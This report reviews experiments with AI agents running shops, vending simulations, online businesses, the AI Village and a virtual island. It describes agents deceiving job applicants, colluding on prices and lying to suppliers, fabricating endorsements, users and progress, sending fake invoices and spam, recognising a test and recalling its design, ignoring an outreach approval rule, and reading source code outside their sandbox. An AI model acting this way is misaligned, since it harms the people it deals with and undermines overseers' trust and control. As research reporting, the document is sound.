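In April 2026 Andon Labs opened its next, much bigger shop, Andon Market in San Francisco, managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, designed the brand and commissioned a mural. It watches the shop through security cameras. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that hands purchasing, customer messages and deliveries to sub-agents.

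Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna did not tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that disclosing this would hurt its chances of hiring them. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. According to Moneywise, Andon Labs staff also approve significant purchases, which limits Luna's freedom to run the store.

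Soon after the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported mistakes in the staff schedule and large unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *On Running a Real Business*, which Luna wrote 13 days after the opening, reported growing revenue, deals with local artists and a book club.

The store lost money, as the founders had predicted. By September, the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which collects reports from SFGate and *IEEE Spectrum*. Sales fell far short of even the cost of running the AI. At an average loss of $8,000 a month, the remaining money would last about seven and a half months. It could last longer, because the early spending probably included one-off costs, but the store would still need to improve a lot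 to survive a three-year lease.

An SFGate reporter who visited the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon was the only customer. The clerk could not sell the reporter an Olipop soda and said to pick up a telephone and buy it from Luna, the shop's AI agent. Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. One employee told *IEEE Spectrum* that the job felt almost like running the store, with Luna as "an AI that has a checklist". Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a stray coaster and asking for somebody to remove it. Another worker still called Luna a decent manager because it was flexible about time off.

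In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. It then recommended dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out. Stan quotes Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, who thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. Like Claudius, which went back to giving discounts, Luna made a sensible rule but did not keep applying it.

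### Vending-Bench

Tests in a real shop are slow, and nobody can repeat one with a different model and the same customers. Andon Labs therefore also tests agents in Vending-Bench, a simulation that predates the office fridge. In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in "meltdown" loops about something irrelevant, and they rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly connected to when the context window filled up, which casts some doubt on the companies' explanation for the newsroom collapse.

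The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 to run a vending machine for one simulated year. The agent finds suppliers online, orders by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. It pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if it can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver something other than what they promised, or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds.

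The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs, so unsold stock counts for nothing. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In late September 2026, the leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave these scores:

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
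| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,500 |

The best agents keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices from suppliers, but they still have a lot of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance. The estimate does not come from a person playing the game. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that rate it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000.

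Newer models do not always do better. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon Labs' explanation that Fable recognized it was in a test and recalled details from the paper about it, including that every product had a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. Fable treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customer complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and refund demands. But it placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and bargained weakly. Its suspicion may have made it cautious, although models can buy cautiously for other reasons. Either way, its low score is weak evidence of how it would run a shop it took to be real.

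### Lying to suppliers and rivals

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents coordinated their prices, which would be illegal for real competitors in the United States. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

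Both articles give $11,182 as Opus 5's winning result in this contest. That figure is the model's unrounded average from its solo runs on the leaderboard, so it is not evidence that breaking agreements with rivals earned the model more money.

By September, the newest models had stopped colluding but were still deceiving suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four arena games, kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of not telling suppliers when they shipped an order twice.

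The instructions probably encourage this behaviour. The agent is told it will be judged "solely" on its bank balance, and it faces no legal consequences for deceiving a simulated supplier. An agent that recognises the simulation might also treat lying as part of a game. The behaviour could still cause harm outside the simulation, because a business owner could easily give a real agent similar instructions.

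### What the simulation leaves out

Most of the difficult people in Vending-Bench are suppliers, and its customers mainly respond to prices. The simulation therefore tests whether an agent can bargain with opponents, but not whether it can refuse a friendly colleague. Refusing colleagues mattered more than bargaining in the office and newsroom shops. In the newsroom, one person spent 140 messages trying to convince the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine.

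Claude models were too generous in the real shops and dishonest in the simulation. Anthropic attributes the generosity to training models to be helpful. One guess is that a customer chatting on Slack resembles the users a model learned to please, while a supplier demanding more money resembles an opponent. But the generous models were also older than the dishonest ones, so the difference may come from the models instead of the setting. If the setting does explain it, a good score against simulated suppliers is weak evidence of how an agent will treat real customers.

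The simulation also guarantees some demand, so an agent that stocks popular drinks at reasonable prices will sell them. Luna had to work out what passers-by in one neighbourhood wanted, and chose a lot of things they did not need. The simulation's software also keeps accurate stock records, while the newsroom shop depended on Stern's records and on honest customers.

The real shops are also imperfect evidence. Their customers were unusual, because Anthropic's staff enjoyed breaking the system and the journalists got a better story when it failed. Each shop was a single trial, and no person ran the same shop for comparison. A human shopkeeper might also have struggled to make a profit beside a fridge of free drinks, but probably wouldn't have given away the stock because of forged meeting minutes.

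### Starting a business from nothing

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tests whether agents can find customers. At the end of November 2026, three models each started five real online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. Faisal (2026) lists the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Agents could not get help from people or contact strangers to sell to them. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

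| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Astra won without selling anything. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data. The calculation was correct for this contest, since an agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten all 15 businesses. But the ranking is a poor measure of the ability to run a business. Claude's agents made sales to real people, including four each for Santa Picked Up and Rescheck Desk, and that is better evidence of commercial ability than Astra's small loss.

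Profit is a poor measure over three days because money spent on advertising or a website may not pay off until later. It works better over a year, as in Vending-Bench 2, but it still doesn't measure harm to other people. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026) describes a test in which seven agents each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then billed strangers a total of $12,431 for work it had not done, though Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a public forum and spammed them. If some of the people Qwen invoiced had paid, a test that counted only profit would have ranked it above agents that failed honestly.

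The result also depends on which costs count. Bottleneck Labs' agents spent about $360 on real purchases, but running the models cost around $2,800. An agent could make a profit on its sales that doesn't cover the cost of running the model.

### Better models or better rules

Vending-Bench is the clearest evidence that better models help, because every model does the same task with the same tools. GPT-6 Astra made about twice as much money as GPT-5.5. Claude's uneven scores suggest that general improvement doesn't always make a model better at running a shop. Still, the best models can now keep trading for a simulated year, whereas in early 2025 every model had some runs that failed.

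The office shop's improvement is much harder to explain because Anthropic changed the model, tools, prompts and staff between the two phases, and kept adjusting them. Showing Claudius what each item had cost removed an obvious cause of loss-making sales, and Anthropic counts the requirement to research prices among its most useful changes. Both changes would probably have helped the old model too. But a better model may be needed to follow a procedure reliably for months, as Luna's forgotten attendance policy suggests.

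The newsroom trial tested both versions with the same customers, but the second version had both a better model and an extra layer of supervision, so the trial could not separate the effects of the two changes. Together, they were not enough to stop customers who were determined to get free snacks. The second version resisted for a while and then gave everything away, as the first had.

A more informative experiment would run the old and new models with both the old and new scaffolds, in four otherwise similar shops. If Sonnet 3.7 with the phase-two tools did nearly as well as Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement would be due to the scaffold. The shops would also need new customers, because Anthropic's employees had grown tired of asking for discounts by the end of phase two, which may explain part of the improvement in profits.

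## The AI Village, a group of agents working in public since 2025

AI Digest, a research project that tracks what AI can do, runs the AI Village, where it gives the same group of agents one job after another and lets anyone watch. The agents in Andon Labs' shops, by contrast, each had one job. Since April 2025, agents in the Village have raised money for charity, put on events, sold T-shirts and emailed many strangers.

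### How the Village runs

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and letting them pursue their own goals, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. AI Digest started with four agents running for two hours each weekday. Kozobarich (2026), an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that 27 agents were running for eight hours a day by summer 2026. That is 27 times as many agent-hours per day.

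Binksmith describes the set-up in *How the AI Village works*. Nearly every agent runs on a different model. Each has its own computer, email account and memory file, and all of them share a group chat. After about 40 actions, such as clicks or messages, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down whatever it chooses to remember. The agent then starts afresh with only its notes and the latest events. When the notes get too long, it has to shorten them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, so some agents have memories going back more than a year.

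Goals usually last one to three weeks, though the first ones took over a month and a set of individual goals ran from July to November 2026. In some weeks the agents choose their own goals. Until the summer of 2025, anyone could write in the chat, and visitors helped the agents but also sent them on pointless errands. Since then, the organisers have typically sent the goal and one to four further messages a week.

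To test whether this general-purpose scaffold was holding the agents back, the organisers added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They noticed no major difference between the two copies over four months. The comparison was informal, but it makes the scaffold a less likely explanation for the failures below.

### Raising money for charity

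The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible. The agents picked Helen Keller International, later added the Malaria Consortium, and set a target of $7,000, according to a memory file that AI Digest published. They raised $1,984 in 38 days.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account and sent out a press release. It also wrote a thank-you email to donors and made up an address to send it to. Reddit suspended OpenAI's o1 for being a bot. GPT-4o kept pausing itself, once for 12 hours, according to the AI Village launch post. The agents spent so much time on planning documents and progress trackers that the organisers had to urge them to do something else.

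In spring 2026, the organisers set a similar goal for much newer models, this time for Doctors Without Borders. Gemini 3.1 Pro soon reported, in a post titled *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed*, that the agents had raised $235 and beaten the previous year's total. But the $232 was only a figure the agents had seen on one agent's page. After an organiser told them the real total, Gemini 3.1 Pro published a correction titled *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* The campaign ended with $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. That was about a quarter of the 2025 total.

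*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to a loss of human interest. In 2025, most donations came from viewers, who could talk to the agents. By 2026 the chat was closed and AI agents were no longer a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

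The newer agents did make better material, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. The money raised was a poor measure of their ability because it depended heavily on the size and mood of the audience, but advertising a charity to readers who have no money was still a bad decision.

### An event for a hundred people

For their second goal, the agents planned to write an interactive story. The organisers hinted that this was a little unambitious, so the agents combined it with a suggestion from Twitter and decided to celebrate the story with 100 people in person.

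AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that OpenAI's o3 then took charge of finding a venue and worked from a budget that did not exist. The agents sent eight emails to venues in nearly four weeks, and one venue quoted a price of $7,500. The organisers eventually told the agents to pick a park. o3 also claimed to have a phone for calling venues, and later a mailing list of 93 people. The other agents recorded the list in their memories and searched for it for four days, even though several people told them it had never existed. The search took about eight of the 48 hours the agents spent on the goal.

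On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco. A volunteer who had answered a tweet from Sonnet read the story aloud, and the audience voted on what should happen next. The agents fell far short of their target, but they had written a story, built a website, found a host and got strangers to attend.

A year later, four newer agents had one week to organise another event. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that they agreed on a plan and a venue on the first day. But they had far more help. Larissa Schiavo, the volunteer from 2025, was now assigned to assist them, and offered two venues, signed the rental agreement and did the shopping. More than 70 people said they would come, and 15 attended.

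The agents were much better at preparing for the event than at running it. Claude Opus 4.8 corrected the venue's address before it appeared on the flyers, but it missed its cue to welcome the guests because it was updating its memory. Kimi K2.6 missed two cues. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both announced the same help sheet, one of several such duplications that day. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent confidently identified it as a knife, another as a piece of cloth or strap, and a third as a blank white rectangle.

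### T-shirts and a psychology experiment

In June 2025, each agent had to open its own merchandise shop and compete to make the most profit. Claude Opus 4 made $126, Claude 3.7 Sonnet $68, o3 $39 and Gemini 2.5 Pro $22, according to the organisers, AI Digest. Many of the customers were probably followers of the Village.

Several agents were wrong about their own progress. o3 thought it had no orders when it had eight, and Opus misread its sales page. Sonnet reported sending promotional emails and setting up pages on Instagram and Google, until a fan pointed out that none of this had happened. A tendency to exaggerate success can't explain both Sonnet's error and o3's, since o3 undercounted its orders, but neither agent had checked its claim.

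In September 2025, the agents had two weeks to design and run an experiment on human subjects. They chose to study whether an AI's personality affects how much people trust it. The organisers had to stop them from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed, then discovered that they had never put the different personalities into the experiment. All participants had answered under the same conditions, so the responses couldn't be used to test whether personality affects trust. Recruiting 39 people was still an achievement, because CAPTCHAs kept blocking the agents.

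### Three hundred emails

The most serious episode began in October 2025 with the goal "reduce global poverty as much as you can". Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that helps people find out which benefits they qualify for, and the Claude agents emailed charities about it. The only replies were two refusals from Heifer International, and Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* traces what happened to those replies.

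Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it. Sonnet soon told other charities that Heifer found the tool valuable. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted it. Opus 4.1 had received one of the refusals and recorded it correctly, but its notes also contained Sonnet's claim. Over dozens of emails, Opus made the claim stronger, eventually writing that Heifer was "deploying globally".

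The next goal was to make a popular daily puzzle, and this time the agents did not start from a misleading claim. Sonnet 4.5 made things up immediately. The others were accurate for the first five to ten emails, then began to invent users. Sonnet 3.7 wrote testimonials from teachers who did not exist. A test of three emails per agent would have missed most of these fabrications.

Over the two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. GPT-5 sent seven emails, with some made-up endorsements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones. Most of the Claude agents had also started out truthful, and Gemini stopped at seven emails, so this does not show that Gemini was more honest than Claude.

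In November 2025, Tekofsky had found no case in which an agent stated an intention to lie and then lied. For its review of 2025, the AI Village team searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, or about one in every 1,700 summaries. In these cases, the agents had reported false web addresses or actions they never took. The count leaves out most of the falsehoods, because the agents rarely mentioned deception in their reasoning. For example, monitoring Sonnet 3.7's reasoning for signs of lying would not have revealed that it was about to invent user numbers for the puzzle, because it noted only that such figures would "demonstrate relevance".

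The organisers first told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. In April 2026, they added a tool that agents must use to request approval before contacting people. The organisers approve a request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. A refusal tells the agent not to send the email but does not block it. Gemini 3.1 Pro sent pitches to journalists until an organiser reminded it of the rule.

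### Loops and hardened memories

Gemini 2.5 Pro has been in the Village since April 2025 and had run for more than 2,000 hours by November 2026. It often gets stuck. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile written by Claude Sonnet 5.5, reports that the model posted nearly identical "I will wait" messages hundreds of times, sometimes while remarking that it was in a loop.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also attributes its own mistakes to faults in its environment. During the merchandise contest it kept clicking in the wrong place, concluded that the system was broken and published a plea for help from "a Trapped AI". The organisers fixed its computer and persuaded it to change its mind. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* recounts that in 2026 it wrote a manifesto about a "hostile, intelligent adversary". The organisers then gave all the other agents the goal of helping it. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini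 2.5 Pro!* (2026), the other agents got it to run network tests, which disproved its theory, and it retracted the manifesto that afternoon. According to its profile, the retraction did not last.

Other agents had a milder form of this problem. During a week of debates in 2025, they focused so much on recording software bugs that an organiser repeatedly told them to get back to debating. They could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported.

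Kozobarich thinks the memory system makes such errors worse. When an agent shortens its notes, it tends to keep the conclusion and drop the doubts and reasoning behind it, so in the next session it treats the conclusion as fact. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on one website were mostly talking to themselves, and sensibly noted that it should avoid those threads. After it compressed its memory, the note had become a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

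Taking more notes doesn't seem to help the agents. They write handbooks, histories and lists of lessons learned, but they seldom reread them and later rediscover the same lessons. They can also search the Village's whole history, but what they find rarely changes how they work.

### Older and newer models

The organisers report that agents from late 2025 did much better than those from early 2025. o3 regularly dropped its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, but GPT-5.2 had not done so by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks that would have led Gemini 2.5 Pro to give up.

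The fairest comparisons are between old and new models working on the same goal in the same week. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches while Sonnet 3.7 played eight. For an online museum, Opus made 18 exhibits while Sonnet made eight. These figures measure speed, not quality. The only checkmates in the tournament came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, instead of choosing their own moves.

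The repeated goals give the opposite impression.

| Goal | 2025 | 2026 | What changed besides the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | $1,984 | $510 | Visitors could no longer chat with the agents, AI agents were less of a novelty, and the charity was different |
| Hold a public event | 23 people | 15 people | The agents had one week instead of 33 days, a rented venue and an experienced organiser |

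Social media followed the same pattern. Sonnet 3.7 gained over 400 Twitter followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 struggled to reach ten during the 2026 fundraiser. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose individual goal was to maximise its followers, had about 145 when Twitter suspended its account, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. People probably followed the first agents out of curiosity, since the later models are unlikely to be worse at writing tweets.

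Both kinds of result can be right, because newer models do more work and make fewer gross errors, but the agents have not become much better at making people care, which the outcomes of these goals depend on. AI Digest has also run a few of the goals with a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole Village, so adding more agents seems to have increased activity without improving results much.

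### What agents did when they could choose

During holidays and free weeks, the agents mostly wrote and built things. On one early holiday, they wrote a 160-sentence science fiction epic together. In August 2025, Opus 4 played the number puzzle *2048* and Sonnet 3.7 wrote an eight-article newsletter about AI, but the group spent most of the week recording supposed bugs. In October, they made generative art, news digests and a bot that fetches NASA's picture of the day. The agents were still told to choose something in these weeks, unlike agents in experiments that give them no task.

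The agents' choices show some initiative, but few of them began with something another person needed. On another holiday, they built a project to collect environmental photos from the public but couldn't share a working link to the form for two days. Loosely worded goals led to similar work. While four agents organised the three-hour 2026 event, the others, whose goal was "Surprise each other!", made 253 web pages about it, most of which recorded it minute by minute. When Gemini 2.5 Pro's goal was to write a web serial, it produced more than 3,000 chapters by mid-October 2026, and Opus 4.8 corrected the continuity errors.

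An agent's choices also depend on its history. One that has spent months reading notes about bugs is likely to look for more bugs in its free time, whereas a fresh copy of the same model might do something else.

### A field site

Kozobarich describes the Village as closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment, and Tekofsky compares the work to anthropology. The comparison is fair, because a single well-documented case is enough to show that agents can organise a public event, or that four of them will search for an imaginary file for four days. Observers also don't have to anticipate these behaviours, whereas a test designer would. For example, floomf2653 mentions in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* that Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to repay a loan on a prediction market, which few people would have thought to test for.

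The Village provides much weaker evidence about causes. Each model usually has one copy with one memory, so nobody can tell whether Gemini 2.5 Pro's suspicion comes from the model or from an unlucky first month. Running a few fresh copies of Gemini alongside the old one would help separate these explanations. Agents also influence one another. When o3 wasted everyone's time with its mailing list, the other models looked less capable than they were.

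AI Digest followed up one observation with an experiment. During a contest to win as many games as possible, agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others copied them and scored more. AI Digest then reran the contest without shared information, and the agents stuck with whichever game they had tried first. This is good evidence that the chat had helped them.

The record is also so large that the organisers say they can report only a fraction of what happens. The episodes they choose are often the funny ones, so their blog is a poor guide to how often agents go wrong. They rely on language models to summarise the rest, and those summaries contain errors. One of them, AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro listed no products, although the organisers counted four orders from its shop. Another, AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much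 as you can* (2025), reports that no charity replied, although Heifer sent two refusals. In June 2026, AI Digest made more than a year of full transcripts available to researchers, who can now check the summaries and count how often each behaviour occurs.

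## Agents left without a task

During free weeks in the AI Village, the organisers still tell the agents to choose a goal. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 gave agents no goal at all. An agent in ordinary use can be in a similar position, for example when it finishes a job early or gets an instruction too vague to follow.

### Thirty hours on an island

The most controlled of the three studies, *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), left 13 identical agents alone for 30 hours, each on its own copy of a virtual island. The agents, all nicknamed Eko, ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Each had a body, which *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) describes as a two-legged lobster. Each agent could do six things: move to a position, jump, stop, pick up an object, place it and throw it.

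The island had raised platforms, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. Its highest point, the Spire, was too high to reach by jumping from the platform below. The rock had a hidden function that produced new cubes if an agent threw it hard enough. The agents got a text list of every object with its position, size and colour, but no pictures.

Every hour, the software reset the island to its original state and started a new session for the agent. Only the agent's own files carried over, including a log of events and a separate file for knowledge and techniques.

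Nobody assigned the agents a task, so the interpretation of the study depends on what else they read. These are the most important lines.

| Where or when the agent read it | Exact words |
|---|---|
| Opening of the added system prompt | "You are a being living in your world." |
| A personality file called SOUL.md | "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." |
| The next line of that file | "You love exploring and learning new things." |
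| Start of every hourly session | "Begin" |
| Whenever the agent stopped | "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." |
| Five minutes before each reset | "You will be reset in 5 minutes. Update your workspace memory files now." |

The system prompt also told the agents to adopt the personality in SOUL.md and to "avoid wasting time in an endless response loop". The blank knowledge file included suggested labels such as "verified" and "hypothesis". The instructions and files didn't mention games, drawing or building, but the agents had a curious personality to adopt, objects to handle and a file for recording experiments.

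The researchers added a sandbox after agents in some early runs read the island's source code or found other agents' runs and started interacting with them. Some also worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it was testing.

### Bowling, butterflies and standing still

The agents built towers, climbed, laid out patterns on the ground, invented sports and tested how the island worked. Eight of the 13 reached the Spire, the first in its second hour and the last in its thirtieth. Four built a tower at least ten blocks high.

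Agent 9 accidentally threw the ring into the sea, then built a stone heart in the ring's memory. In later sessions, with the ring back in place, it used the ring as a basketball hoop, then set up blocks as bowling pins and rolled the rock at them. Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight blocks and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Agent 2 lost several objects and built a memorial too. Wright recounts that it walked to each point of the compass and then stood at the memorial's centre for the rest of the session.

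Agent 10 took up juggling and wrote a program that reported 50 successful rounds with two blocks in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that this was impossible, because a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The program had mostly been grabbing the blocks again just after letting them go. Agent 10 cancelled its record and tried again under stricter rules.

The agents also spent time doing nothing. After finishing a model of a spiral galaxy, agent 9 wrote that it was resting on the edge and answered each request to continue with a single full stop. Agents 11 and 12 were also idle at times. RFID世界网's *AI独处30小时会自创游戏* (2026), a Chinese translation of MIT Technology Review's article on the study, reports that agents often just stood there until the next request to continue.

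The published timelines probably understate this idleness. Claude Opus 4.7 produced them from the transcripts and was told to merge anything shorter than five minutes into a neighbouring activity. The hourly restarts also kept the agents busy. In earlier runs without restarts, agents became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idle loops. The study is therefore good evidence of what Claude does over 30 hours when restarted every hour, but weaker evidence of what it would do over 30 hours without restarts.

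### How identical agents grew apart

All 13 agents started with the same model, files and island, but they soon developed different habits. Agent 12, the most extreme case, never stepped onto a raised platform, and in each of 25 consecutive sessions it drew a new figure on the ground, such as a butterfly, an anchor or a sailboat.

Its notes explain much of this. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that jumping lifted it only about two centimetres, and it advised its future self not to waste time on climbing. Jumping worked well for the other agents, especially when they jumped while moving. Because every new session began with these notes, one bad early test could keep Agent 12 from climbing for the whole run. It also kept a list of its finished drawings, which it checked each hour before choosing something new.

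A language model's replies vary by chance, so 13 copies will make slightly different first moves. On the island, the notes preserved those differences and added to them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the divergence came from the notes, because every agent had them. Running some agents without lasting notes would help separate the effect of the notes from that of chance.

The choice of model mattered too. Cloos and colleagues gave the same instructions to five agents running GPT-5.5 in Codex and five running Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. Each model ran in its own company's scaffold, which may account for part of the difference.

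### What the agents learned

In the second half of the study, the researchers gave each of the 13 agents four challenges, with an hour for each. They gave the same challenges to 13 new agents whose memory files were blank. Both groups used the same model, so any advantage had to come from the original agents' notes.

| Challenge | Agents with 30 hours on the island | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 6 |
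| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar to the new agents, but two managed only four blocks | Everyone built more than four blocks |

In the first challenge, the 12 original cubes are enough for only two towers. To build a third, an agent has to know, or discover within the hour, that throwing the rock produces more cubes. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as eight against two would occur in only about one in 25 such experiments.

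To find out which notes mattered, the researchers deleted every mention of one belief from an agent's files and reran the challenges five times with the original files and five times with the edited ones. Agent 2 averaged six towers with its notes on the rock and two without them, but its scores in the other challenges did not change.

Deleting a note sometimes helped. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and agent 7 built significantly taller towers without the note. Agent 1 had a note about throwing in mid-jump, which sends a block much higher. Without it, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a block onto the Spire by throwing. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the other challenge, probably because it went back to the slower but more reliable method of carrying them up and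 placing them.

The mid-jump throw surprised the researchers, who did not know it was possible on their island. Codex had written part of the island's software and had added a rule nobody asked for, which lets a thrown object keep some of the thrower's speed. Six of the 13 agents discovered the effect. Agent 9 then predicted that a throw on the way down would not go as high, and confirmed this with a test. The agents' explanations were less reliable than their tests. One agent wrongly concluded that the ring flew further because of its aerodynamic shape, although the island had no air resistance.

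The deletions are strong evidence that specific notes caused specific abilities, at least in the three agents the researchers edited. The evidence that play is a good way to learn is much weaker. The new agents had no experience of the island, so the comparison shows only that 30 hours there are better than none. A third group that spent the 30 hours practising towers and throws, or following orders to explore, might have done better. Free exploration did have the advantage that the agents learned useful things before anybody had decided what to test.

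### Whether it counts as play

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play that researchers have described in people and animals: inventing rules and obstacles, returning to an activity in varied forms, treating objects as something they are not, and pursuing goals for their own sake. The agents showed all four. Gordon Burghardt, a psychologist whose criteria the team used, agrees that the work meets some of them, according to *MIT Technology Review reports AI agents invented games, drawings* (2026).

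Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at UC Berkeley, was impressed but thinks behaviour alone can't settle whether the models are playing. In Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026), Yiu says they may be, but it could also be that "they're just trying to abide by the prompt, trying to imitate humans".

Phillip Isola, a co-author of the paper, concedes much of this, calling Eko "an artifact that learned from our culture", which Anthropic's engineers trained and the researchers then put on an island. But Isola argues that Eko still does surprising things, and that these contribute to its later skill. Nathan Cloos also admits that it could all be role-play, but argues that the agents were not merely fantasising about playing, because the playing helped them learn. Both answers are about the effects of the behaviour, whereas Yiu's doubt is about its motive, so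 all three could be right.

The paper contains some evidence that the curious personality in the prompt was neither necessary for the behaviour nor enough to produce it. The researchers ran five more Claude agents without SOUL.md and with a system prompt that contained little more than where to find their files and the island. These agents took up about as wide a range of activities as the original 13. The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents had the full instructions but did much less.

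The request to continue is harder to rule out, because the five extra agents got it too. An agent that receives "please don't stop" whenever it pauses has been asked to do something, even if nobody has said what. The researchers could instead send a message saying that doing nothing is equally acceptable, and see whether the agents still go back to their games. If they did, it would be much harder to say that the agents were only following instructions.

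Imitation is even harder to separate from play. The agents can't have been repeating memories of this island, because it did not exist when their model was trained. But bowling, basketball and constellations all come from people. Children also get most of their games from other people, so an agent that borrows a game may still be playing it. The juggling record is just as ambiguous. Cancelling it looks like respect for the rules of a game, but developers also train coding agents to notice impossible results and run the program again.

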